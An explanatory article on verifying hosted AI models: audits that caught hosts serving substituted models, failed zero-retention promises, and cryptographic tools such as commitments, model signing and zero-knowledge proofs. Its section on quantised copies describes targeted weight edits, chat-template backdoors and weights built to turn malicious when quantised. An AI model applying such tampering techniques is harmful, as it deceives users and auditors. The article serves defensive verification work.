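# Cryptographic proofs, hardware attestation and blockchains for checking AI systems, and the distance between their makers and AI developers

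## What needs checking in an AI system, and who has offered to check it

Most people who use a large AI model send prompts over the internet to a company that hosts it, and auditors often have no better access. Neither can tell from the text they get back which model wrote it. The host may have substituted a cheaper model or altered the advertised one, and it may have kept a copy of the prompt after promising not to. Cryptographers, chip makers and blockchain developers have proposed tools for checking these things. The tools aim to provide assurance, meaning evidence that lets an outsider rely on a claim about an AI system without trusting the party that makes the claim.

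A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them. During training, the developer's computers work through a large body of data and repeatedly adjust the weights until the model predicts the data well. Inference is the use of the finished model. The program splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. The pick usually involves some randomness, so the same model often gives different answers to the same prompt, and a customer cannot detect a substituted model by comparing one answer with another.

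Hosts have an ordinary commercial reason to alter the weights. Each weight is a floating-point number, which a computer stores in a fixed number of binary digits (bits), in a form much like scientific notation. Quantisation means storing the weights with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at four, so the quantised version needs fewer chips, and on many tasks it answers nearly as well. Model substitution means serving a different model from the one that the host advertised or an evaluator tested, or serving an altered version of that model, such as a quantised one.

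### How often a host serves something else

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the customer's question into a statistical test. The tester collects answers from an endpoint, the address at which a host offers one particular model, and answers to the same prompts from a copy of the model that the tester trusts. Write S(A,B) for the average number of positions at which an answer from source A and an answer from source B to the same prompt have the same character. With P for the trusted copy and Q for the endpoint, the test computes

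D = S(P,P) + S(Q,Q) − 2·S(P,Q).

If both sources follow the same distribution, D is zero apart from sampling noise. D grows when answers resemble others from their own source more than those from the other source, and the tester rejects the endpoint if D passes a threshold. In simulations that compared tokens instead of characters, the test caught quantised and watermarked versions with a median success rate of 77.4%, using ten answers per prompt. Outright swaps were easier to catch, and the test missed only some of those between members of the Llama family, Meta's series of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), catching about three in four.

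In the summer of 2024 Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 endpoints at which nine companies served four Llama models, with Meta's published weights as the reference. Eleven endpoints differed. The rule was lenient, since an endpoint failed only if its answers departed both from the full-precision weights and from the common 16-bit version, and a single audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any optimisation that changes a model's output. A failure does not establish fraud: quantisation, a watermark or a mistake in the sampling settings would all produce one. But some gaps were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B stood about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo does. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose endpoints all passed; the paper discloses the tie and states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

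Some resellers offer access to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. They sell GPT-5 or Gemini at a discount, or in countries where the developers do not sell, in breach of the developers' terms. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They audited eight models at each of three services by fingerprinting, which means sending chosen questions and matching the replies against a database of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was a model other than the advertised one. Two endpoints that sold GPT-5 gave replies resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Three more endpoints matched the advertised model, but their replies differed unusually strongly from those of the official version.

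The researchers tested the fingerprinting method on six endpoints they had built themselves, so they knew the true models. It wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 3% of the time and missed a substitute 5% of the time. At those rates, 24 endpoints should produce fewer than one false alarm, so chance does not explain eleven. Zhang and colleagues still treat a match as support for substitution and not as proof of it, and one of their own results shows why this caution is sensible. On a set of medical licensing questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's interface and about 37% through each of three resellers, yet the fingerprint identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. The method mostly missed a serious problem with those services. Ordinary benchmarks, in turn, can miss a change of model. Qwen2.5-7B, the apparent stand-in for GPT-4o-mini at one reseller, scores less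 than two points below it on a test of graduate-level science questions, and the gap is wide only on competition mathematics (3.33% against 14.44%).

The figure of 11 of 31 covers hosts of open-weight models in 2024, and the figure of 11 of 24 covers three popular resellers working outside official channels, so neither is a rate for the whole market. Neither study could test whether a leading developer serves the model it advertises on its own interface, because both methods need a trustworthy sample to compare against, and for a closed model the official interface is the only source of one. A host can also change the model behind an endpoint at any time, so passing an audit one week is weak evidence about the next.

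### What hosts did with the prompts

Many hosts offer zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and responses after processing a request. In November 2026, several cases came to light in which the promise had failed or had not helped.

The largest body of evidence came from secrets planted as bait. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reported that a team at the security company Dragos had sent AI services two million prompts, each containing such secrets. Every prompt held a unique web link and a set of fake login keys for an empty cloud account, so the team could trace any use of a key to the prompt it came from (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026). At least three providers showed signs of a breach, and none of them knew until Dragos contacted them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, dates the earliest intrusion to mid-July.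 At one provider, the thieves took every request the team sent during certain short periods, and they were trying some of the keys within hours. At the other two, the stolen requests included some with the zero-retention setting.

Those thefts do not show that the providers had stored anything, because an intruder who watches requests arrive also sees the zero-retention ones. As a source quoted in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) put it, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". Two other cases concern retention itself. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, acknowledged on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including zero-retention ones, stored the links in logs and automatically opened some of them. It said that, apart from the opening of the links, it had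 found no sign of prompts or responses reaching third parties.

In the second and clearest case, Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for other companies, told the software company Notion on 2 November that attackers had reached some of its data. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Notion cut the connection by the next morning and later learned that the stolen material included transcripts of its customers' AI chats, from fewer than 1% of workspaces. Fireworks had promised Notion by contract to retain nothing, according to Cornelißen's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026), and Notion discovered only during its investigation that the endpoints it used had kept data. Fireworks did not discuss Notion in its own bulletin, but said that its inference service keeps no data by default and that the attack had not affected that service.

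OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many competing hosts, responded to the Dragos findings on 22 November. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the company dropped three providers, withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, and found no breach of its own systems. It also listed notices from three hosts, Novita, Together and Phala. Phala sells inference inside protected hardware that should keep intruders from reading prompts. The computer scientist Daniel Kang, whose group at the University of Illinois works on proofs for machine learning, notes that the attacker could read requests at Phala although the hardware worked as designed. Kang's *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (2026) concludes that a zero-retention agreement states a policy but gives the customer no evidence that the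 host's software enforces it.

### The claims, and the people who want them checked

Customers have the most reason to ask which model answered their prompt and what happened to the prompt afterwards. Auditors, regulators and governments have other questions. Most proposals for AI assurance address one of the claims below.

| Claim | Who wants it checked | What they usually have to go on |
|---|---|---|
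| This model produced this answer | Customers; researchers who publish results; developers guarding against tampering | The name on the endpoint, sometimes a statistical test |
| The model in service is the one that evaluators tested | Auditors, regulators, users | The developer's word |
| The developer trained the model on the stated data, with the stated amount of computation | Regulators, rival developers, rival states | The developer's own reports |
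| Someone ran the reported test on this model and got this result | Regulators, customers, the evaluators themselves | A published score |
| The host did not keep the prompt | Businesses, hospitals, auditors with private test questions | A contract |

The second claim matters because a safety evaluation applies only to the version tested, and its results may no longer hold if the developer retrains or adjusts the model the following week. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. Proving which version of a model is running drew considerable attention there, as both feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers have their own reason to want this proof, since it would also reveal an insider who had tampered with a deployed model. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models,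 has publicly committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs to tie them to one specific set of weights.

When an AI system is tested, the developer does not want to hand over its weights, and the auditor does not want to hand over the test questions, which may be sensitive or even classified and lose their value if the developer can train on them. At the workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, a group that builds privacy tools, presented ways to run tests without either side handing over its secrets. An auditor who sends private questions to an ordinary endpoint has to trust the host not to keep them. Kang lists safety auditors, businesses and healthcare applications among those who now rely on that trust.

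Claims about training have to convince the most demanding audience, which is rival developers and governments. OpenAI has written that it could be beneficial to coordinate a slowdown of AI development at critical moments, and leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said that they would prefer a collective slowdown to the present race. No company or country gains by slowing down alone, so each would want evidence that the others had limited their work too. The party being checked may be a government that physically controls the data centre and can take chips apart. A customer who worries that a host is cutting costs faces a much weaker opponent, so a tool that is adequate for the customer can be useless between rival states. For the international case, *AViD Workshop 2026* judges that reports from hardware inside an adversary's own data centre are unlikely to be enough by themselves,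 and that outside measurements, such as power consumption, may hold up better.

### Hashes, signatures and the tools that build on them

In all of these cases, one party, which cryptographers call the prover, makes a claim about a computation, and another, the verifier, checks it. The prover is normally the host or developer. A useful scheme must convince the verifier when the claim is true, prevent a lying prover from passing off a false one, and require little work from the verifier.

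Nearly everything else relies on two older tools. One is the hash function, which takes a file of any length and returns a short string, commonly of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. If a host changes a single weight among billions, the file's hash changes completely, so a hash works well as an identifier for a set of weights. Hashes are poorly suited to checking the results of floating-point arithmetic, because computers round after each operation and the order of operations can therefore change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, for example, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. The chips that run AI models spread their additions over many parallel units, and the order can vary from run to run. Two honest runs of the same computation may then differ in the last digits,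 and occasionally in the token they pick, which makes their hashes completely different.

The other device is the digital signature. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The signer uses the secret key to compute a tag for a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key made the tag and that the message has not changed since. This does not show that the message is true, and a host can sign a false statement about its model.

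The proposed tools close that gap in different ways. A commitment is a short value that fixes data such as model weights, so their owner cannot later change them unnoticed. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A host could use one to prove that its committed weights produced an answer while keeping the weights secret. Attestation is a signed report from hardware of which software it has loaded. It usually comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. Recomputation runs the same model on the same input again. A ledger is an append-only record that several parties share, and a blockchain is one kind of ledger.

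### Three groups and one ambiguous word

The people behind these tools are often grouped under the label "crypto", which causes confusion because the word has several senses. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the research consortium IC3 (the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts), distinguishes three. The oldest is cryptography, the techniques for storing, sending and computing on data securely. The second is cryptocurrencies, including the tokens, exchanges and financial services built around Bitcoin, Ethereum and similar systems. The third is a cultural movement that prizes open participation and avoids trusted intermediaries. The survey uses the word for all three and for protected hardware as well. That suits a broad survey, but it obscures who has worked with whom. Below, "cryptography" means the science of securing data and computation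 against adversaries, and "blockchain industry" means the companies, foundations and developers that build blockchains, tokens and the services on them. "Crypto" appears only in titles and quotations.

Academic cryptographers supply definitions, protocols and proofs of security. The blockchain industry has supplied much of the demand and the engineering. Allen and colleagues credit blockchain developers with being among the first to widely adopt several advanced cryptographic tools, and with driving the development of zero-knowledge proofs. The two groups overlap. The survey was written by people from universities such as Cornell Tech, Princeton and Yale and from blockchain companies such as Ava Labs, Flashbots and Offchain Labs.

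No one on that list gives an affiliation with the third group, AI developers, meaning the companies and teams that train and serve the leading general-purpose models. Yet most of the tools depend on these developers. Outsiders can run a statistical test or plant bait without permission, which is how Gao, Zhang, Moore and their colleagues made their discoveries. But as Gao and colleagues point out, the company that runs a model has to agree to produce a cryptographic proof with each answer. Allen and colleagues judged in August 2026 that the two fields were "still in the very early stages of meaningful integration".

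## Commitments and signatures on model weights

A developer can keep its weights secret and still publish a commitment to them, a short cryptographic value that ties it to those weights. Anyone who later receives part of the weights, or a proof about them, can check whether the developer has swapped them since. Most of the stronger tools for checking AI systems start from such a commitment. As Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the prover and verifier must agree on which function the prover claims to have computed, but a large model is too big for most verifiers to handle, so the commitment has to stand in for it.

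### Binding and hiding

To commit to data m, the prover picks a random string r, computes c = Com(m, r) and publishes c. To open the commitment, the prover reveals m and r, and the verifier recomputes c. Course notes from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, define the two properties a commitment scheme needs. The scheme is binding if nobody can feasibly find two openings (m, r) and (m′, r′), with different data m and m′, that both give c. It is hiding if nobody can feasibly tell a commitment to a given m from a value drawn at random. Notes from Stanford compare a commitment to a locked, opaque box, because the recipient cannot see inside and the sender cannot change the contents after handing it over.

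A bare hash, c = H(m), is binding, because opening it to two different files would require a hash collision. It does not guarantee hiding, because anyone who can guess m can hash the guess and compare. If m is either "yes" or "no", computing two hashes reveals which. A full set of secret weights is far too long to guess, but if a company commits to an unmodified copy of Llama and claims the model is original, anyone can hash Llama and see the match. Small pieces of a model are easier to guess. Four 4-bit weights have only 65,536 possible combinations, and a laptop can hash them all in under a second.

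Computing H(m, r) with a long random r solves the problem, because anyone guessing m would also have to guess r. The usual proof of this treats H as a perfectly random function, an idealisation that other notes from Stanford mark as controversial. *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing* (Halevi and Micali, 1996) avoids this idealisation with an efficient scheme whose security rests only on the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash. Developers of open-weight models don't need hiding, so they can publish a plain hash.

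### Checking one block out of a million

To check the hash of a file, a verifier needs the whole file, which for a model with 70 billion weights means 140 gigabytes. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, lets the verifier check a small piece alone. Suppose the prover cuts the weights into eight blocks, B1 to B8. It hashes each block to get h1 to h8, and then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains:

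- h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), h56 = H(h5, h6), h78 = H(h7, h8)
- h1234 = H(h12, h34), h5678 = H(h56, h78)
- root = H(h1234, h5678)

The root is the commitment. A verifier who holds only the root asks for B3. The prover sends the block and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The verifier hashes B3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result equals the root, B3 is the block the prover committed to. To pass off a different block, the prover would need two different inputs with the same hash somewhere along that path. A prover that wants to keep the neighbouring blocks secret also mixes a random string into the hash of each block.

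Every doubling of the number of blocks adds one hash to the check. With 2^20 blocks, about a million, the check needs twenty hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The 140-gigabyte model would have blocks of about 134 kilobytes, and the verifier would handle roughly a millionth of the file. Updating the tree also takes little computation, because altering one block affects only the hashes between it and the root. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes Merkle trees partly for this reason, since models can exceed a terabyte and developers modify them repeatedly.

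Opening a few random blocks is still a weak test of a whole model. Suppose a verifier can work out independently what each of N blocks should contain, and a cheat has altered m of them. Checking k random blocks catches the cheat with a probability between 1 − e^(−km/N) and km/N. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) applies this standard bound to model files. Among 2^20 blocks, 3,150 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered blocks. If the cheat altered only one block, the same number of checks has a 0.3% chance of finding it.

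Proof systems have to catch a single wrong number among billions, and many do it with a polynomial commitment, a short value that fixes a polynomial of limited degree and lets the prover later prove its value at any point the verifier picks. Take a computation with n multiplications. The prover forms polynomials A, B and C whose values at x = 1, 2, …, n are the left factors, the right factors and the claimed products. All n products are right exactly when A(x)·B(x) − C(x) is zero at each of those points, that is, when it equals Q(x)·(x−1)(x−2)…(x−n) for some polynomial Q. After the prover commits to A, B, C and Q, the verifier picks a random point z. The prover then proves the four values at z, and the verifier checks that they satisfy the equation. Two different polynomials of degree below 2n agree at fewer than 2n points, so with a million multiplications and arithmetic modulo a 255-bit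 prime, a false claim survives with a probability below 1 in 2^230. A Merkle tree cannot do this by itself, because it can only prove stored entries and z is almost never one of them. Polynomial commitments take more computation than Merkle trees, and the difference is considerable for a model with 400 billion weights.

### Who published the file

A commitment fixes the data but doesn't reliably show who produced them. On the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), the security engineer Mihai Maruseac notes that several accounts on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, offer Llama models. One belongs to Meta, and others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious versions to show that a familiar name doesn't prove who published a model. A digital signature addresses this problem because only the holder of Meta's secret key could sign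 as Meta. In practice, publishers sign hashes, so one small file identifies both the data and who vouches for them.

Watermarks and fingerprints rely on a model's behaviour instead. A watermark is a signal built into a model's output that a detector can find later. Anchuri and colleagues point out that it shows that some AI model produced the text, but not that a specific model ran correctly. The fingerprinting that Zhang and colleagues used on resellers is meant to identify a specific model, but it gave a wrong answer a few percent of the time. Comparing hashes almost never gives a wrong answer, but it requires access to the file.

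Maruseac leads the main effort to make signing routine for models. OpenSSF, with partners including NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, released version 1.0 of a signing tool in April 2025 and a written standard that June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature can cover the weights, configuration files, tokenizer (the table that splits text into tokens) and datasets. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing does not change the model.

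Publishers can sign with a long-lived key, but anyone who steals it can sign malicious models. The tool's recommended method is Sigstore, a free signing service for software. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that account for a short time.

NVIDIA was the first large adopter. It has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) reports the same for its Command models on Hugging Face. IBM began signing its Granite models with version 4.0, though its *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls the feature experimental. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has tried signing models automatically at upload, under the uploader's account, as OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes. In all these cases the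 user downloads the model, whereas someone who uses a closed model over the internet has no file to check against a signature.

Checking lags behind signing. In July 2026 Maruseac, by then at OpenAI, still described automatic checks as future work for PyTorch and JAX, the programs that most developers use to run models. Maruseac also said that Ollama, a popular tool that downloads models in the background, had not yet built them in. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that checking is still manual on the servers that load models for customers. Delay is a poor reason to skip the check, because hashing a model while it downloads added less than 0.1% to the delivery time in Kliukovkin's measurements. A separate pass after the download added up to 53%.

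A signed statement can still be false, so *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats each one as a claim by a named party. The party may claim that a model has a certain hash, that it came from certain inputs by a certain process, or that it reached a certain score on a test. Users decide which parties to believe, and trust a party less after catching it in a false claim. CoSAI also recommends signing as early as possible, because a signature added at publication would be just as valid if the weights had already been sabotaged. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged a colleague's training run by corrupting a saved copy of the model.

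### Different hashes, nearly the same model

Developers usually sign full-precision weights, while people who run models on their own computers mostly use quantised copies made by someone else. A quantised copy behaves almost like the original but has a different hash, so users can't verify it with the developer's signature. The person who made the copy can sign it, but a dishonest one could also sign a sabotaged copy.

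The better test is to repeat the quantisation and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai checked how often outsiders could do this for the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a common format for quantised models. Of the 198 that held model weights, none recorded all the inputs their test required. For 148 of them, outsiders could obtain the source weights and calibration data, and only a record of the software environment was missing.

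That record matters because processors round differently. Some compute a·b + c in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With the same weights and recipe, two ordinary computers produced different files in three of the four formats that Liu and Tsai compared. The difference had no practical effect on quality. In one format, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 for one version and 10.744 for the other. A single compiler setting made the two machines' files identical in all four formats.

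The researchers then tried to rebuild eight published files from four repositories. Using only the published descriptions, they could rebuild one. After they also specified the compiler setting and the exact format of each table of weights, seven matched the published files bit for bit on a standard PC processor. The eighth came from an older version of the software and never matched.

Liu and Tsai also tested accepting any copy that is close enough to the original, using statistics that separate harmless rounding differences from tampering. The statistics detected random tampering once it affected more than about 0.2% of the weights, but missed a targeted attack that made tiny changes to the numbers representing a single word. After one such edit, the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two prompts and failed on a third, which is enough to show that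 a close copy may still have been tampered with. An exact rebuild would expose any such edit, but it would not help against a developer who prepares the original weights so that they turn malicious when someone quantises them honestly.

### Same weights, different behaviour

The reverse case, in which a host changes what users see without changing any weights, is harder to handle with a commitment. The host can rewrite the system prompt (the instructions placed before the user's text), add a filter that blocks or replaces some answers, or give the model a search tool. Attackers have used this method too. Liu and Tsai cite backdoors hidden in the chat template, the file that arranges a conversation into the form a model expects.

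A signature over the whole folder reveals a change to the template if the template is in the folder. Hosts normally keep system prompts and filters elsewhere, but they could commit to those as well. OpenSSF plans to extend signing to the instruction files that steer AI agents. An evaluator who wants a test result to carry over to the deployed system would need commitments to all of these parts, not only a hash of the weights.

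### One provider, two commitments

Binding stops a provider from changing the data behind a commitment, but the provider can still issue two different commitments. An auditor could receive the root of a carefully trained model and customers the root of a cheaper one. Both could open any block and find that it matches their root, and they would notice the difference only if they compared roots. Anchuri and colleagues mention fairwashing as a motive, in which a provider serves users a biased model and swaps in an unbiased one for the audit.

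The defence is to have everyone read the commitment from the same place, such as a public ledger. Sigstore offers a version of this for signed models. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, it records signatures in a public log called Rekor, where anyone can find a second signature from the same provider. Honest providers often release new versions, so a second entry need not mean fraud. The auditor and customer still have to check that they are using the same entry.

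A provider can keep the committed weights on a disk, open any block on request, and still answer every prompt with a smaller model. The commitment doesn't show that an output came from running the stated program on the stated input, an assurance Allen and colleagues call computational integrity. No improvement to the commitment can provide this assurance, because the provider computes the commitment before any prompt arrives, and its value is the same whichever model produces the answer.

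## Zero-knowledge proofs that a given model produced an answer

A host that has committed to its weights can attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. The customer then checks the proof against the published commitment, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) explains. Using zero-knowledge proofs for machine-learning computations is called zkML.

Such a proof should have four properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can always produce a proof that passes. Soundness means that a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. The proof should also be zero-knowledge, and succinct enough that checking it takes much less work than running the model. A zkSNARK has all four properties and fits in a single file, which the verifier can check without exchanging messages with the prover.

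The proof shows that a model with a given architecture and the committed weights, run on a given prompt, outputs a given answer. It keeps the weights and all the intermediate results secret, but not the architecture. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026), like the earlier systems it builds on, assumes that the customer knows the architecture, so a developer that regards its architecture as a trade secret would have to disclose it to customers.

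The prover starts by making a polynomial commitment to the weights. It does this once per model, and the remaining steps once per request.

### Writing inference in whole numbers

Proof systems calculate in a finite field, which in the simplest case consists of the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with addition and multiplication modulo p. If p is 7, then 5 + 4 = 2 and 5 × 4 = 6. The number p − 1 serves as −1. Field arithmetic involves no rounding, so the prover and verifier always get the same result, whatever order they add numbers in.

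Floating-point numbers are poorly suited to this arithmetic. A proof could imitate their rounding bit by bit, but every addition would then take many field operations, so zkML systems normally quantise the model to integers. Suppose a system stores each number as a whole number of hundredths. A weight of 0.731 becomes 73, and an activation (a number that one layer of the model passes to the next) of 1.42 becomes 142. Their product is 10,366 ten-thousandths. To get back to hundredths, the system divides by 100 and rounds to 104, which represents 1.04, compared with about 1.038 before any rounding.

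A field has no rounding operation, so the prover supplies the rounded result and a remainder, here 104 and −34. It then proves that 10,366 = 104 × 100 − 34 and that the remainder lies between −50 and 49. Without the limit on the remainder, the prover could claim that the result was 0 and the remainder 10,366.

The prime p also has to be large enough that totals don't pass it and wrap round to small numbers. A sum of 16,384 products of signed 8-bit numbers can reach about 264 million, well below a 31-bit prime.

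When a model is quantised for the proof, the proof covers the integer version, which gives slightly different scores from the floating-point version and will sometimes pick a different token. If a host answers with one version and proves with the other, some of its honest answers will fail the check. An evaluator who tested the floating-point version has, strictly speaking, tested a different function from the one the proof covers.

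### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying matrices, and a check that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s shows why a verifier need not repeat it. Take the matrices

- A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]
- B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]
- C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]], which the prover claims is A times B.

The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (1, 2), and multiplies both sides by it. Br is (17, 23), and A(Br) is (63, 143). Cr is also (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the prover changes the 50 to 51, Cr becomes (63, 145), and the verifier rejects the claim.

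The verifier multiplies a matrix by a vector three times instead of multiplying two matrices. For n × n matrices, this takes 3n² multiplications, while computing the product by the ordinary method takes n³. With n = 4,096, that is about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

The prover must not know r in advance. If it knew that r would be (1, 2), it could change the bottom row of C from (43, 50) to (45, 49), and Cr would still be (63, 143). If the verifier draws r at random from the field after the prover has fixed C, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p. A wrong C differs from the true product in at least one entry, and for any choice of the other entries of r, only one value of the entry that multiplies the wrong one makes that row's error cancel out.

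### The sumcheck protocol

Freivalds's verifier still has to read all three matrices. In a language model, B would hold secret weights, and A and C would usually be intermediate results that the customer should not see either. The sumcheck protocol, from around 1990, reduces the same claim to one value of a polynomial for A and one of a polynomial for B.

Number the rows and columns 0 and 1, and write each matrix as a polynomial whose value at (x, y) is the entry in row x and column y:

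- A(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y
- B(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y
- C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy

C(1, 1), for example, is 50. The polynomials also have values at points that correspond to no entry, and the rule for matrix multiplication carries over to them:

C(x, y) = A(x, 0)·B(0, y) + A(x, 1)·B(1, y).

The protocol then runs as follows.

1. The verifier picks a random point, say (2, 3), and the prover claims that C(2, 3) = 100.
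2. The prover sends the polynomial g(z) = A(2, z)·B(z, 3), which works out as 40 + 18z + 2z².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the claim. It gets 40 + 60 = 100.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say z = 4, and computes g(4) = 144.
5. The prover proves that A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16. Their product is 144, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose the prover again claims 51 in place of 50. The last term of C becomes 5xy, and C(2, 3) becomes 106. The true g gives a total of 100, so the prover has to send a different polynomial that gives 106, such as 40 + 24z + 2z². At z = 4 this false polynomial equals 168, but the values of A and B still multiply to 144. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so a false claim at this stage goes undetected with a probability of at most 2/p.

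Each doubling of the number of columns in A adds one round, so for a width of 4,096 the prover sends twelve quadratics, or 36 numbers. For square matrices of that size, the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong product is at most 48/p, which is negligible for a 128-bit prime. Systems that use smaller primes for speed draw their random points from a larger field.

B holds weights, so the prover proves the value of B in the last step from the commitment it published earlier. A holds the layer's input, which is the previous layer's output, so the verifier treats the value of A as a new claim about that previous layer and runs the protocol again. The two parties work backwards in this way from the answer to the model's input, as Sanjaya and colleagues describe. Cryptographers call this procedure the GKR protocol after its inventors, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. The prover mixes random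 masks into its polynomials so that the values it reveals don't give away anything about the weights.

### Looking up the non-linear steps

A language model also contains steps that are not sums of products. ReLU, one of the simplest, replaces negative numbers with zero. Softmax uses exponentials to turn a list of scores into proportions. Low-degree polynomials cannot represent these functions exactly, so most systems list the permitted input-output pairs in a public table and prove that every pair the model used appears there.

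A small table for ReLU could hold the pairs (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and combines each pair into input + 10 × output, which turns the table into −2, −1, 0, 11 and 22. If the model applied ReLU to −1, 2 and 2, the prover's list is −1, 22, 22. The prover states how often it used each table entry, and the verifier checks the following equation at a random X:

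1/(X + 1) + 1/(X − 22) + 1/(X − 22) = 1/(X + 1) + 2/(X − 22).

The left side comes from the prover's list and the right side from the table. If the prover claims that ReLU turns −1 into 2, its list contains −1 + 20 = 19. No table entry produces a term with X − 19, so the two sides differ at nearly every X. A real model uses billions of pairs, so the prover uses the sumcheck protocol to show that the two sums are equal instead of writing them out.

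The same method handles rounding, since a table of the numbers from −50 to 49 is enough to show that a remainder is in range. The prover can also show that the model gave the chosen token the highest score by subtracting every other token's score from the chosen token's score and looking up the differences in a table of non-negative numbers.

### From an exchange to a file

So far the verifier has had to be present to supply random numbers. The Fiat–Shamir transformation, proposed in 1986, removes this requirement. The prover hashes the statement and everything it has sent so far, and uses the result as the next random number. If the prover alters a claim to suit the number, the number changes too. A cheating prover can keep trying new claims until it gets a favorable number, so designers choose parameters that make the expected number of attempts impractically large, commonly about 2^128.

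The customer's software can then verify the proof without contacting the host. It recomputes the hashes, checks the sums in each round, and checks the final values against the published commitment and the prompt. Anyone else can repeat the check later, which would help an arbitrator in a dispute between a customer and a host.

### From GPT-2 to billions of parameters

Much of the early work used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose smallest version has about 124 million parameters. In 2024 Kang's group at Illinois published ZKML, a compiler that turns ordinary model files into a form suitable for proofs, and applied it to a reduced version of GPT-2. The same year, zkLLM was applied to a model with 13 billion parameters, with a proving time of about 15 minutes according to dcolley (2026), in *Verifiable AI Inference*. The 2025 system zkPyTorch needed 150 seconds per token for Llama-3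 8B on a single processor core, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take 12.5 hours.

These times are not all for the same task. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) write that zkLLM handled only particular components, such as softmax, and that zkGPT was a partial implementation for a single token. Gailly and several co-authors work at Lagrange Labs, which built DeepProve, so they have an interest in its comparing well with other systems.

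Sanjaya and colleagues, who did not build zkGPT, measured the time and memory it needs to produce a proof. On a machine with 192 processor cores, GPT-2 took 94.55 milliseconds to produce its response, and zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens, about 1,560 times as long. Using more than 16 threads barely sped up the proving, because memory could not supply data fast enough. Although GPT-2 fits on a phone, the prover needed 240.5 gigabytes of memory for 64 tokens and 532.4 gigabytes for 256.

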